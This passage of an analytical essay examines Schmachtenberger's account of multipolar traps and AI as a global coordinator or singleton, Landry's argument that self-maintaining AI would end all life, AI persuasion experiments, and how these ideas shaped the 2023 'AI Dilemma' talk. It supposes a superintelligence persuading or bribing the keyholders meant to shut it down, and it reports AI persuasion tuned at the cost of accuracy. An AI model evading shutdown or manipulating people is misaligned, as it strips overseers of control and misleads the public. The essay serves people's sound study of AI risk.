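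The example assumes the machine treats its list as complete. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building AI that remains uncertain about what people want, so that it asks before doing anything drastic. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A coordinator that allowed for omissions from its list, such as friendship, wouldn't spend all 100 units on health. Nobody has shown that either proposal works at the scale of a civilization.

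When Hagens asked whether people could program AI for wisdom, Schmachtenberger called this "the AGI alignment question" (AGI is AI as general as human intelligence). He and the alignment researchers therefore want much the same thing. His definition of wisdom gives no reason to think a machine couldn't be wise, since people don't have a complete list of everything that matters either.

His best example of wisdom restraining intelligence was the Sabbath. If some people worked seven days a week, they would get ahead and everyone else would have to follow, until nobody had time for their children. Biblical law prevented this by making everyone rest on the same day, on pain of death. Choosing the rule took wisdom, but enforcing it took the death penalty, and enforcement is what a coordinator is supposed to provide.

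### One government or ten

Schmachtenberger objects that a successful coordinator would be "a central point of failure, capture, and corruption", with nothing to check its power. It would belong to the oppressive attractor. Bostrom makes a similar point against his own proposal. If a state ruins its economy today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. None of this would help if one bad government ruled all of civilization. With good enough surveillance, such a government might also last forever.

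Whether humanity is safer with one government or several depends on the danger. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of going badly wrong in a century. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them do is one in 10 billion, while the chance that at least one does is 65%. Humanity is therefore far safer with ten if a bad government ruins only its own country. Real governments copy one another's mistakes, though, so having ten protects against tyranny less than these figures suggest. If any one government could kill everybody, humanity is safer with only one. Schmachtenberger's own fear that ever smaller groups will be able to cause irreparable harm is therefore one of the better arguments for a coordinator.

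Bostrom's definition of a singleton may cover what Schmachtenberger wants. In 2023 he hoped for a new system of collective intelligence that would coordinate the world well enough to prevent global catastrophe, with checks and balances to keep power from concentrating. AI would assist it, as the printing press assisted democracy. To rule out an arms race, this system would have to be able to stop any country from building a forbidden weapon, and that ability would make it a singleton. His objection is therefore to a singleton that nobody can hold to account, rather than to singletons in general.

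### Landry's argument about machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry goes further and argues that even a coordinator with perfect intentions would end by killing everyone. Landry and Rutt, in *Transcript of EP 181*, discussed his large body of writing on the danger. The argument is called substrate-needs convergence, after the "substrate", or physical material, of which a machine or an animal consists. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits it to AI systems that can sustain themselves without people, which would mean running everything from mines to chip factories. The steps are roughly these:

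1. Parts wear out, so the AI must keep making new ones, and its programs change as it learns.
2. The new parts and programs vary in how they affect their surroundings.
3. Variants whose effects lead to more of their own kind become more common, whether or not the AI intended it.
4. Machines and living things need different conditions. Chip-making uses great heat and toxic chemicals, and water and oxygen corrode metal.
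5. No method of control can predict, detect and correct all these changes.
6. The surroundings therefore shift until nothing alive can survive in them.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* describes the AI as a changing population of connected parts, whose combined effects move towards conditions that help reproduce them. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* applies this to a singleton. Selection among the singleton's own parts might pull it away from its goals, whereas people usually assume that whatever the most powerful agent wants will happen. A lay summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, concludes that using AGI at all "will eventually result in total termination of all carbon based life".

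Selection can happen without anyone intending it. A tumour grows because its cells divide faster than their neighbours, even though the patient wants to live. But some species have also evolved better defences against cancer. Elephants have far more cells than people but die of cancer less often, apparently in part because they carry extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying.

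Critics reply that selection needs inherited variation, and that engineers can make copying errors extremely rare. If each stored copy of a digit is wrong once in 1,000 times, taking the majority of three copies reduces the error rate to about three in a million, and using five copies reduces it to one in 100 million. Parts can still differ through wear, and programs through learning, but a leaking pump becomes more common only if a person or program orders more like it. The likeliest danger is parts that pass their tests without doing what the tests were meant to ensure. Factories already have this problem, and managers find many such parts by changing the tests.

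Landry's argument depends on the claim that control must eventually fail. Perfect control of a complicated system may well be impossible, but a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without predicting the weather, because it corrects the temperature faster than the room cools. Landry needs to show that harmful changes would happen faster than the AI could correct them, and "eventually" doesn't specify a rate. A failure that took a billion years would make no practical difference, because the brightening sun would by then have made the Earth uninhabitable.

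Some people have suggested that AI could switch to biological material. According to *The convergent dynamic we missed*, something built like a human, from its proteins upwards, would no longer be artificial, while standardised parts would bring the problem back. A simpler way to avoid the problem is to keep the AI dependent on factories that people run. Landry's argument doesn't cover such a system, and it gives people a good reason never to give AI control of the last of those factories.

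### A perfect coordinator and an accountable one

If the builders succeeded completely and the AI had exactly the goals it should, its makers' bad goals would no longer matter. The AI would detect when a list of measures had left something out, and it could slow down a market that was destroying what it depended on. The objections based on these problems concern the difficulty of building such an AI. Landry's objection would remain, as would the complaint that people would live under a power they couldn't remove.

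That complaint depends on what "aligned" means. If the AI did what people would choose after careful thought, and they would choose to govern themselves, it would leave most decisions to them. If it did whatever it judged best for them, they might be healthy and safe but have little or no say in how they lived.

Bostrom allows for milder versions. Citizens or their representatives could decide a singleton's goals, or a machine could guarantee security so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it. But a machine with a limited purpose could still need broad powers. To stop three people from making a plague in a garage, even an unobtrusive machine would need some way to detect what people do in private buildings.

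Accountability also requires that someone other than the superintelligence be able to shut it down. Suppose ten people each hold a key, any seven can take control of the machine or shut it down, and each keyholder has a 10% chance of being corrupt. At least seven would be corrupt about once in 110,000 cases, and at least seven would be honest about 99% of the time. This arrangement would work very well if the keyholders were independent. But a superintelligence might be able to persuade or bribe them, in which case it would be accountable only for as long as it chose to be.

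Without a coordinator, the traps remain, and refusing to build superintelligence is also a coordination problem, because every company and state that could build it has to hold back. Schmachtenberger said in 2023 that agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap, and gave nuclear deterrence as an example. He called for an agreement to slow AI down, while admitting that "it doesn't look good". Such an agreement relies on the kind of restraint between rivals that he had told Rutt could not last. One agreement among a few builders is a smaller task than coordinating everything, but under Landry's argument it would have to hold forever.

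### Many agents that bargain

AI could also help people reach agreements themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict with a private deal if bargaining were easy enough. Usually it isn't, because people have to find everyone affected, negotiate and enforce the result. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Séb Krier, proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them in moments. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

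In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that a diesel lorry wants to use. The family's agent asks a high price, and the lorry's agent either pays the residents or finds another route. If a neighbour is in labour, the agents drop the price to let her car through. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for its pollution.

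Other writers support the idea. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets (*The Coasean singularity?*, 2026). Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisages agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

On the river, a firm that dumps its waste gains 4 and costs the other nine firms a total of 9, so the nine could afford to pay it to stop. If each firm pays each of the others 0.5 a year for treating its waste, every firm pays 4.5 and receives 4.5, which is more than the 4 it would gain by dumping. All ten end at 0 instead of −5, and agents could arrange the 90 payments in a second.

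However, a firm can do better by staying out of the agreement. Suppose six firms agree to treat their waste and four keep dumping. Each time one of the four stops, the six gain 6 in total, so they can offer that firm 4.1 to stop. If they buy out all four, the river is clean, but each of the six ends at −2.7 and each of the four at 4.1. Every firm would therefore rather be one of the four. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argued in 2000 that this temptation can make Coase's reasoning fail even when bargaining costs nothing.

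The law can reverse the payments. If every firm started with a right to clean water, a dumper would gain 4 but owe the others 9, so it would treat its waste. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights, and leaves this to the courts and democratic politics. He hopes that agents will also make officials easier to audit, but his proposal still depends on the institutions that Schmachtenberger expects money to capture.

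Krier proposes a remedy for neighbours who hold out for an absurd price. Each homeowner privately tells the software the least they would accept from a developer, and the software makes one offer for the group. He says honesty would be the best policy because everyone gets the same price, but that holds only if no owner's figure affects the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, the developer would pay each up to 50, and the price is the highest figure anyone gives. The third owner then gains by saying 45. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, so someone who values a $1 million house at $10 million pays ten times the tax. The tax would discourage bluffing, but only a government could collect it.

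Spreading decisions among millions of agents avoids a single point of failure, but the agents may still inherit the goals of the companies that make them. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. A shop's agent may steer customers towards the shop's own goods. Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, but they will notice a bad price sooner than a harm to strangers. If agents that bluff win better deals, users will switch to them, and competition will eliminate honesty as it eliminated art in the example of the rats.

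The Cosmos Institute published the essay, and a reader objected in the comments there that the rich would have better agents. Krier proposes public vouchers for agents, and would settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of payments. Neither proposal would represent people born in 2150 unless somebody appointed an agent for them.

He also concedes that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and that some risks must never have a price. He leaves those cases to the state, which would set absolute limits on what agents may do. A central authority would therefore still do the hardest part of the coordinator's job, though it would have far fewer other duties.

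AI may help more by making cheating easier to detect than by making deals easier to make. In the repeated river game, firms cooperate only if their rivals would discover dumping soon enough. Monitors that detected it within a week would make cooperation worthwhile without a king, a superintelligence or a payment. This works only if the firms survive the first offence and can respond to it. They would survive dumping in the river, but might not survive the release of an engineered plague.

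## The sensemaking crisis and AI's effect on shared knowledge

A monitor that detects dumping can sustain an agreement only if the firms believe its readings. Schmachtenberger thinks competition ruins this kind of shared knowledge much as it ruins rivers, and that people who can't agree on what is happening can't escape any other trap. Lin (2019), from outside his circle, expressed a similar fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calling information warfare an existential threat in its own right because it could destroy the logic and truth on which democracy depends.

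### Where the gold is

In Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking*, a film from August 2019, Schmachtenberger explains that anyone who knows where the gold is gains by keeping quiet, and may gain more by sending a rival to dig somewhere else. He sees the same secrecy and misdirection in a poker bluff and in secret weapons programmes. Companies use at least secrecy when they withhold a breakthrough in cancer research until they can profit from it.

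On The Jim Rutt Show the same year, he added that technology now lets competitors produce falsehoods in huge numbers and tailor them to a type of person, or even to one individual. Eventually people can't separate signal from noise, so they can't coordinate, even though their choices have become far more powerful. Deception also occurs within each side. Intelligence agencies mislead each other when they compete for budget, and officers in the same agency do so when they compete for a promotion. He calls this "fractal defection" because the pattern repeats at every scale.

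People can mislead without lying. In the film, Schmachtenberger calls a statement truthful if the speaker believes it, true if it matches the world, and representative if it gives a fair impression of the whole. Drug companies can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, so they fund large trials of synthetic drugs but few of herbs. Even if every published result were true and truthful, doctors would still know much less about herbs. A fact-checker can't correct this, since no single statement is false.

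A sequel, Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking V*, presented the Consilience Project as an attempt to fix the problem. The project's essays are about the "epistemic commons", the places where people try to understand public issues together and the norms and institutions that help them. In an essay on propaganda, the project compares information warfare to a nuclear arms race. Both sides keep improving their methods until nobody can use language to cooperate. Propagandists suffer too, since the CIA and the KGB both deceived their own governments about how well their campaigns were going.

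In *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century*, the Consilience Project also argues for a cause that has little to do with rivalry, which is that public issues have become complex faster than people can learn about them. A fisherman could once understand the sea well enough by sailing on it, but he now needs scientists to tell him about its acidity and microplastics. If this is the main cause, the public would still be confused even if people stopped lying.

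### Rivals who expose one another

Competition also gives people reasons to reveal the truth. In 2020 Hindenburg Research, which stood to profit if the truck maker Nikola's share price fell, reported that Nikola had filmed a truck rolling downhill to make it look as if it worked. Opposition parties and rival newspapers have similar motives. Patent law gives inventors about twenty years of exclusive use in return for publishing how their inventions work, although Schmachtenberger lists intellectual property among the ways people withhold information.

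This protection is weakest when all the competitors benefit from the same falsehood. For about forty years, most research on the safety of leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, whom the industry paid. Oil companies that sold leaded petrol had little to gain by contradicting him. The challenge came in 1965 from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead while working out the age of the Earth. Schmachtenberger's argument therefore applies best to lies that a whole industry shares, which are common in multipolar traps.

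### How doubt protects a trap

In the repeated river game, a fairly patient firm gained by dumping only if its rivals would take more than seven years to notice. Suppose they would normally notice after five. If the firm can delay them by three more years by disputing the measurements, it will dump. It only has to create doubt, which is much easier than convincing anyone that the water is clean.

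The trap can also become harder to escape when people distrust appeals for honesty. In *The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication*, the Consilience Project observes that people at both political extremes now treat an appeal for honest discussion as a trick. This resembles a stag hunt, since both sides would gain from an honest conversation but neither wants to be the only honest one. The project adds that once people recognise something as a sign of good faith, others will fake it.

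Some signs of good faith, such as a respectful tone, are easy to fake. But a firm that lets its rivals sample its waste pipe at any hour gives a sign that a dumper couldn't copy without being caught. Many institutions, including audits and public tenders, rely on this principle, and they don't require anybody to trust a stranger's motives.

Efforts to counter propaganda and misinformation can also spread distrust. The Consilience Project admits that exposing propaganda may help a propagandist whose aim is to make people suspicious of everything. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues found some support for this in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks and media-literacy lessons made people less likely to believe false claims, but also more sceptical of true ones.

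But people can solve many problems without repairing the whole epistemic commons. Exposing China's illegal CFC emissions required only a few laboratories and governments that accepted their results, and voters didn't have to agree about anything else. Taiwan's public institutions have kept working despite heavy foreign disinformation. Bad information makes traps harder to escape, but these cases count against the claim that it makes escape impossible.

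### Out-arguing champion debaters

In 2022 Schmachtenberger expected AI to move from choosing which articles people see to writing articles for each reader, in whatever voice that reader liked. Someone had already used AI to fake recordings of Schmachtenberger's voice. In an interview on Civilization Emerging, he imagined cults forming automatically around invented leaders. *Artificial Influence* (2023) listed several reasons AI might become more persuasive than people. It can write many replies and choose the best, it never tires, and it has no reputation to lose.

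Researchers have since tested this on a large scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first two, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unpolitical:

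| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| The best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap with the AI but didn't close it. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

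The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI changed behavior as well as opinions. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

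There is less support for Schmachtenberger's prediction that falsehoods would be tailored to each person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Giving the AI information about the person, such as their existing views or their age and party, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

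He was right about the low cost, though. The researchers had models draft at least a dozen replies and send the one that another model rated most persuasive. This was the first advantage *Artificial Influence* had listed. The method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A group with little money could do this too.

The most worrying result is that the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, based on a check of 466,769 claims. A campaign that tested several chatbots and kept the most persuasive would therefore tend to get a less accurate one, even if nobody in it wanted to lie. Its rivals would then have a reason to do the same. This is close to the process Schmachtenberger describes.

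### From changed minds to a misinformed public

Experiments showing that chatbots can persuade people don't establish that they damage what a society knows. If a campaign's chatbot talked to 2% of voters and moved each by 13 points, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, which would leave about a tenth of a point. That could matter in a very close election, but the participants were paid volunteers, and real voters may close the chat. If the other side has an equally good chatbot, the effects may largely cancel out. Whether voters end up better or worse informed depends on what the chatbots tell them.

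Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that people were exaggerating the danger from AI-made falsehoods. They reasoned that the internet already contained more misinformation than most people would ever look at, so any more would mostly go unread. They also argued that better fakes would add little because crude ones already satisfied the people who wanted them, and that there was little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals worked well.

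Suppose a reader believes 90% of the true reports she sees and 20% of the false ones. If one report in ten is false, about 98% of what she believes is true. If nine in ten are false, only a third of it is. AI could cause this change by producing many false reports, even if none were especially convincing. But only the reports she sees count, so false reports elsewhere won't affect a reader who relies on one careful newspaper.

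So far the evidence on quantity mostly favours the sceptics. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI was writing about half of the new ones. But people had written about 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. That figure excludes any fakes the fact-checkers missed, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low one.

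Large totals can also mislead about older propaganda. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that Americans shared Russian propaganda hundreds of millions of times during the 2016 election. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. They found no measurable relation between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

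The sceptics' case is weaker for conversations with AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote mainly about content that people read or watch. In the 2025 experiments, talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. People also choose to consult chatbots, so the argument that nobody looks at the extra material doesn't apply to them.

The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 7% of people across 48 countries and territories, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news each week. The same year, journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four leading assistants for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. No rival had to deceive anybody to produce these errors. Newer models may make fewer, but readers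 who can't tell which answers are wrong still have to check them all.

Chatbots can harm shared knowledge even when they are accurate. The Pew Research Center found that Google users in March 2025 clicked on a search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. The result is a tragedy of the commons: each reader saves time, but newspapers lose visits that help pay for reporting, and eventually there may be less reporting to summarise.

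AI may also make people's ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another (*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, 2024). If scientists used AI to suggest hypotheses and got similar ones, they might all miss the same answer, though a study of short stories is weak evidence about how scientists work.

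### The same skill used to correct people

AI's ability to produce relevant facts quickly can also help people give up false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months (*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, 2024). A professional fact-checker found that nearly all of the AI's claims he checked were true. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

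Ordinary use, in which nobody tells the AI to persuade, looks more reassuring. In British experiments in 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people who researched political questions with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet.

AI can also help groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that reads people's opinions on a question and drafts a statement the group might accept. In their 2024 study, participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Such a system would help people who misunderstand one another, but the statement a group agrees on can still be false.

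Forecasting is a better test of knowledge because events show who was right. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave about 1,000 people either an AI assistant or a weaker alternative, and the assistant improved their accuracy by roughly a quarter. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistant made the group's combined forecast worse by making people think alike.

Researchers decided what the AI should try to do in all these studies, but elsewhere whoever pays for it usually decides. A company that sells an assistant to engineers has a good reason to make it accurate, because a wrong answer can break their machines. A political party has less reason to, because its chatbot can succeed even if voters believe it only until polling day. The incentives that Schmachtenberger worries about therefore still matter, but they differ greatly between uses.

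### Better than when?

The word "crisis" suggests that people once made sense of the world better. The Consilience Project says in its executive summary that it aims to "restore the health" of the information commons, but its writers look back to different periods. In a 2021 essay on democracy, it praises the salons and letter-writers of the Age of Reason. It also observes that the media and schools have lost "their former monopoly on consensus reality", a monopoly that better fits the age of broadcasting.

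Neither period is an obvious model. Schmachtenberger said in 2022 that an educated person in 1776 could be an expert in almost everything technical. But when George Washington fell ill in 1799, his doctors followed accepted medical practice and drained perhaps 40% of his blood, and he died within a day. In 1798, Congress had made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, and officials used the law against opposition newspapers.

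When a few sources determine what most people accept as true, coordination is easier, but people can coordinate on a mistake. In 1964, when three television networks dominated, Americans got more of their news from the same sources than they do now. That August, the government reported two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Congress then authorised force in Vietnam with only two votes against.

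The longer trends are mixed. Gallup found that 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media in 1976, compared with 28% in 2025. But trust doesn't measure knowledge, and some of the earlier trust was misplaced. The Pew Research Center found that Americans knew about as much about public affairs in 2007 as in 1989, despite the arrival of the internet. In 2022, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues compared surveys from different years and found no general rise in belief in conspiracy theories. The last two studies are evidence against a collapse in shared knowledge, but they can't rule out damage that surveys don't measure or that began later.

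One version of Schmachtenberger's argument doesn't assume that people once understood the world better. In the 2019 film, he acknowledged that disinformation goes back at least to Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war, but said that its speed and scale have increased, as has the power of the people who have to decide. Suppose a government once made the wrong decision 10% of the time, and each mistake did 1 unit of harm. If it now errs only 5% of the time but each mistake does 10 units of harm, the average harm per decision has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 units, even though the government understands the world better than before.

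This version is much more plausible, but it calls for something other than restoring the past. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false. To make such a mistake less likely, the superpowers needed better satellites and a second way to check, not better public debate.

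## How the framing reached the public AI debate in 2023

Schmachtenberger's ideas about AI probably reached more people through Tristan Harris than through his own interviews. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against products built to capture people's attention. He was the main subject of *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary about social media. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Hagens says the film reached over 100 million people. Harris says Netflix keeps its viewing figures private, so outsiders can't check this number.

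### A friend and mentor

On 25 June 2021, the Center for Humane Technology's podcast ran a long conversation with Schmachtenberger. In the notes for the episode, *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), the center called him "a friend and mentor of Tristan Harris" and looked forward to using "key frames" from the conversation in later episodes. That November, Harris and Schmachtenberger appeared together on Joe Rogan's podcast, then the most popular on Spotify.

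Harris's listeners heard a different list of generator functions from the one Schmachtenberger had given Rutt. Rivalry and exponential technology were now separate generators. The third was "the subsuming of our substrate", which covered damage to people's attention as well as to nature. The list no longer included the point that breaking things is easier than building them. Separating rivalry from technology matters because if the danger is one multiplied by the other, reducing either will help, but if each is a generator in its own right, a civilization has to deal with both. The center reported Schmachtenberger's view that a civilization that failed to do so would "inexorably self-terminate".

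### "The AI Dilemma"

Harris told Hagens that the push to work on AI came from people inside AI companies, who phoned him and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, in January 2023. The callers said that a big jump in capability was coming, that the race between companies was out of control, and that Harris and Raskin should alert Washington and the public. The two interviewed about a hundred people and turned the interviews into a talk for officials, journalists and technologists in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the version they recorded on 9 March, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin, 2023). The center released it as a podcast on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

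They built the talk on three rules, which the Center for Humane Technology set out again in *The Three Rules of Humane Tech* (2023). One is that a new technology uncovers "a new class of responsibility". For instance, nobody needed a legal right to privacy until cameras were cheap, and then Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, had to help invent one. The other two are that a technology that makes its owners more powerful sets off a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate.

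Harris and Raskin's two rules about races are close to Schmachtenberger's argument about rivalry and technology, but they do not hold for every race. The race to the Moon between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, ended with a landing rather than a disaster. A race becomes dangerous when contestants can go faster by skipping precautions and other people bear most of the harm. Harris and Raskin thought both conditions applied to AI, and their rules work better as a warning to look for these conditions than as a prediction.

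Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a program decides which posts each person sees. Companies that competed for attention had to make their feeds ever harder to leave. Harris and Raskin blamed this competition for addiction, polarisation, false news and the breakdown of democracy, and considered first contact a loss for humanity. They called chatbots and image generators the "second contact", and wanted governments to act before these systems became as entangled with schools, elections and the press as social media already was.

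Social media is a good example of a multipolar trap, since a network that shows less gripping posts will lose users to networks that show more gripping ones. The amount of damage this competition did is less certain. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The participants became slightly happier and less polarised over policy, though they knew less about the news. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months in 2020, the users spent less time on the sites without becoming measurably less polarised. Feeds could still do harm over many years, but these experiments don't come close to showing that humanity lost.

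The talk also clearly echoes Schmachtenberger's wording when Harris and Raskin say that anyone who tackles addiction, disinformation and mental health one by one will be playing whack-a-mole and will never get to the "generator function". But Harris didn't need Schmachtenberger to notice races. He dates his insight into the competition for attention to 2013, when he wrote an internal presentation about it at Google, a year before Alexander's essay on Moloch.

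The message spread quickly. In a March television interview, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Harris told the American news anchor Lester Holt that companies can't deploy AI so quickly "and also get it right". In June, according to the Center for Humane Technology's list of media coverage, he and other experts met President Biden to discuss AI. The conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt interviewed him in August for *Technologist Tristan Harris On “The Social Dilemma,” “The A.I. Dilemma” and “The Trust Dilemma”* (2023). Hewitt found him extremely persuasive and expected him and Raskin to frighten many people.

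### Half of AI researchers

Near the start of the talk, Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. They asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The figure is also the first takeaway in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast notes, *The AI Dilemma* (2023).

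The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, whose essay on slowing down AI the center recommended two weeks later. Her team wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each question went to only some of them, so fewer than 200 answered the one about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%. Harris and Raskin left out the quoted words, which cover futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them.

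That April, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that the claim rested on so few answers. The response rate was also only 17%. If half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 8.5% to 91.5%, depending on what those who didn't reply thought. The wording mattered too. Other respondents were asked about AI causing the same outcomes for any reason, and their median estimate was only 5%, even though this broader risk includes loss of control and so can't be less likely.

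Grace and colleagues repeated the survey on a larger scale in late 2023, with similar results. Of the 2,778 researchers who replied, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Harris and Raskin were therefore roughly right about what researchers say, but their comparison with a plane is weaker. Aircraft engineers can estimate risks from tests and decades of accident reports, while no such record exists for superintelligence. Most of the respondents also weren't building the most powerful systems.

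The figure also fits badly with the rest of the talk, because it is about a danger that Harris and Raskin set aside. They told their audience that they weren't there to discuss an AI that becomes smarter than humans and escapes control, though they considered it a real concern. They talked mostly about fake voices, automated hacking and the speed of deployment.

### Moloch by another road

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Harris signed the letter, which describes an "out-of-control race" but doesn't mention Moloch. When Tegmark discussed the letter with Fridman (2023), in *Max Tegmark*, he used "Moloch" to mean the pressure that keeps companies from slowing down alone even if their leaders would like to. The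 episode notes link to Alexander's essay. Tegmark and Schmachtenberger therefore share that essay as a source, and the evidence doesn't require either to have learned the idea from the other.

Liv Boeree, a former poker champion with a background in astrophysics, had access to both sources. According to Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she founded Raising for Effective Giving in 2014, and it has raised more than $14 million for charities. This places her among the effective altruists, many of whom read Alexander. She also recorded a long conversation about Moloch with Schmachtenberger. In her TED talk *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (Boeree, 2023), released in November 2023, she discussed beauty filters and sensational news before turning to the AI industry, which she thought was falling into "Moloch's trap".

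She hoped AI companies would compete over safety instead, in a race to the top. This works only for safety that customers can see. A business that buys a chatbot can tell whether it gives rude answers, but not whether it would help a stranger make a virus.

Other similarities are even weaker evidence. In July 2023, Vox ran an article that called AI a "tragedy of the commons", a phrase Hardin had made famous in 1968. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled an AI race in which teams skimp on safety. Anyone who described such a race in 2023 could have drawn the idea from economics, the history of nuclear weapons, or news about Microsoft and Google.

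There is therefore strong evidence that Schmachtenberger influenced Harris. He probably influenced Boeree too, but there is no evidence that he influenced Tegmark. Even for Harris, the evidence shows only where certain words and frames came from. It doesn't show that the public debate would have gone differently without Schmachtenberger, since the people who phoned in January were already worried about a race.

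### What fell away

In 2021 the center had presented Schmachtenberger's whole argument, including his call for a new cultural Enlightenment. Under that argument, the people, "comprehensively educated and enabled by humane technology", would have to manage global risks. By March 2023, the center was asking for much less, and none of its requests required giving up private property or ending the rivalry between states. It asked companies to coordinate and test their systems for longer and journalists to explain the stakes, and it said the burden of proof should fall on those who make AI.

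Schmachtenberger kept making the larger argument in his own long interviews that year, including those with Hagens in the spring and at Oxford in September. In them, he presented AI as speeding up every other part of the metacrisis. "The AI Dilemma" covered the race between companies but not his doubts that companies or states could coexist with such technology at all.

Harris and Raskin had good reasons to leave this out. They were speaking to people who could draft a bill or assign a reporter but had no way to legislate a new civilization. But leaving it out changed the argument. Schmachtenberger had called it "formally impossible" for law to end the traps, whereas Harris and Raskin wanted new laws and agreements. On this point they are closer to Rutt in his role as cheerful sceptic, and the record on CFCs supports them. It also left them without an answer to their own remark about whack-a-mole,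 because if coordination made AI safe but the incentives stayed the same, the next powerful technology would start another race.

### Chaos and dystopia

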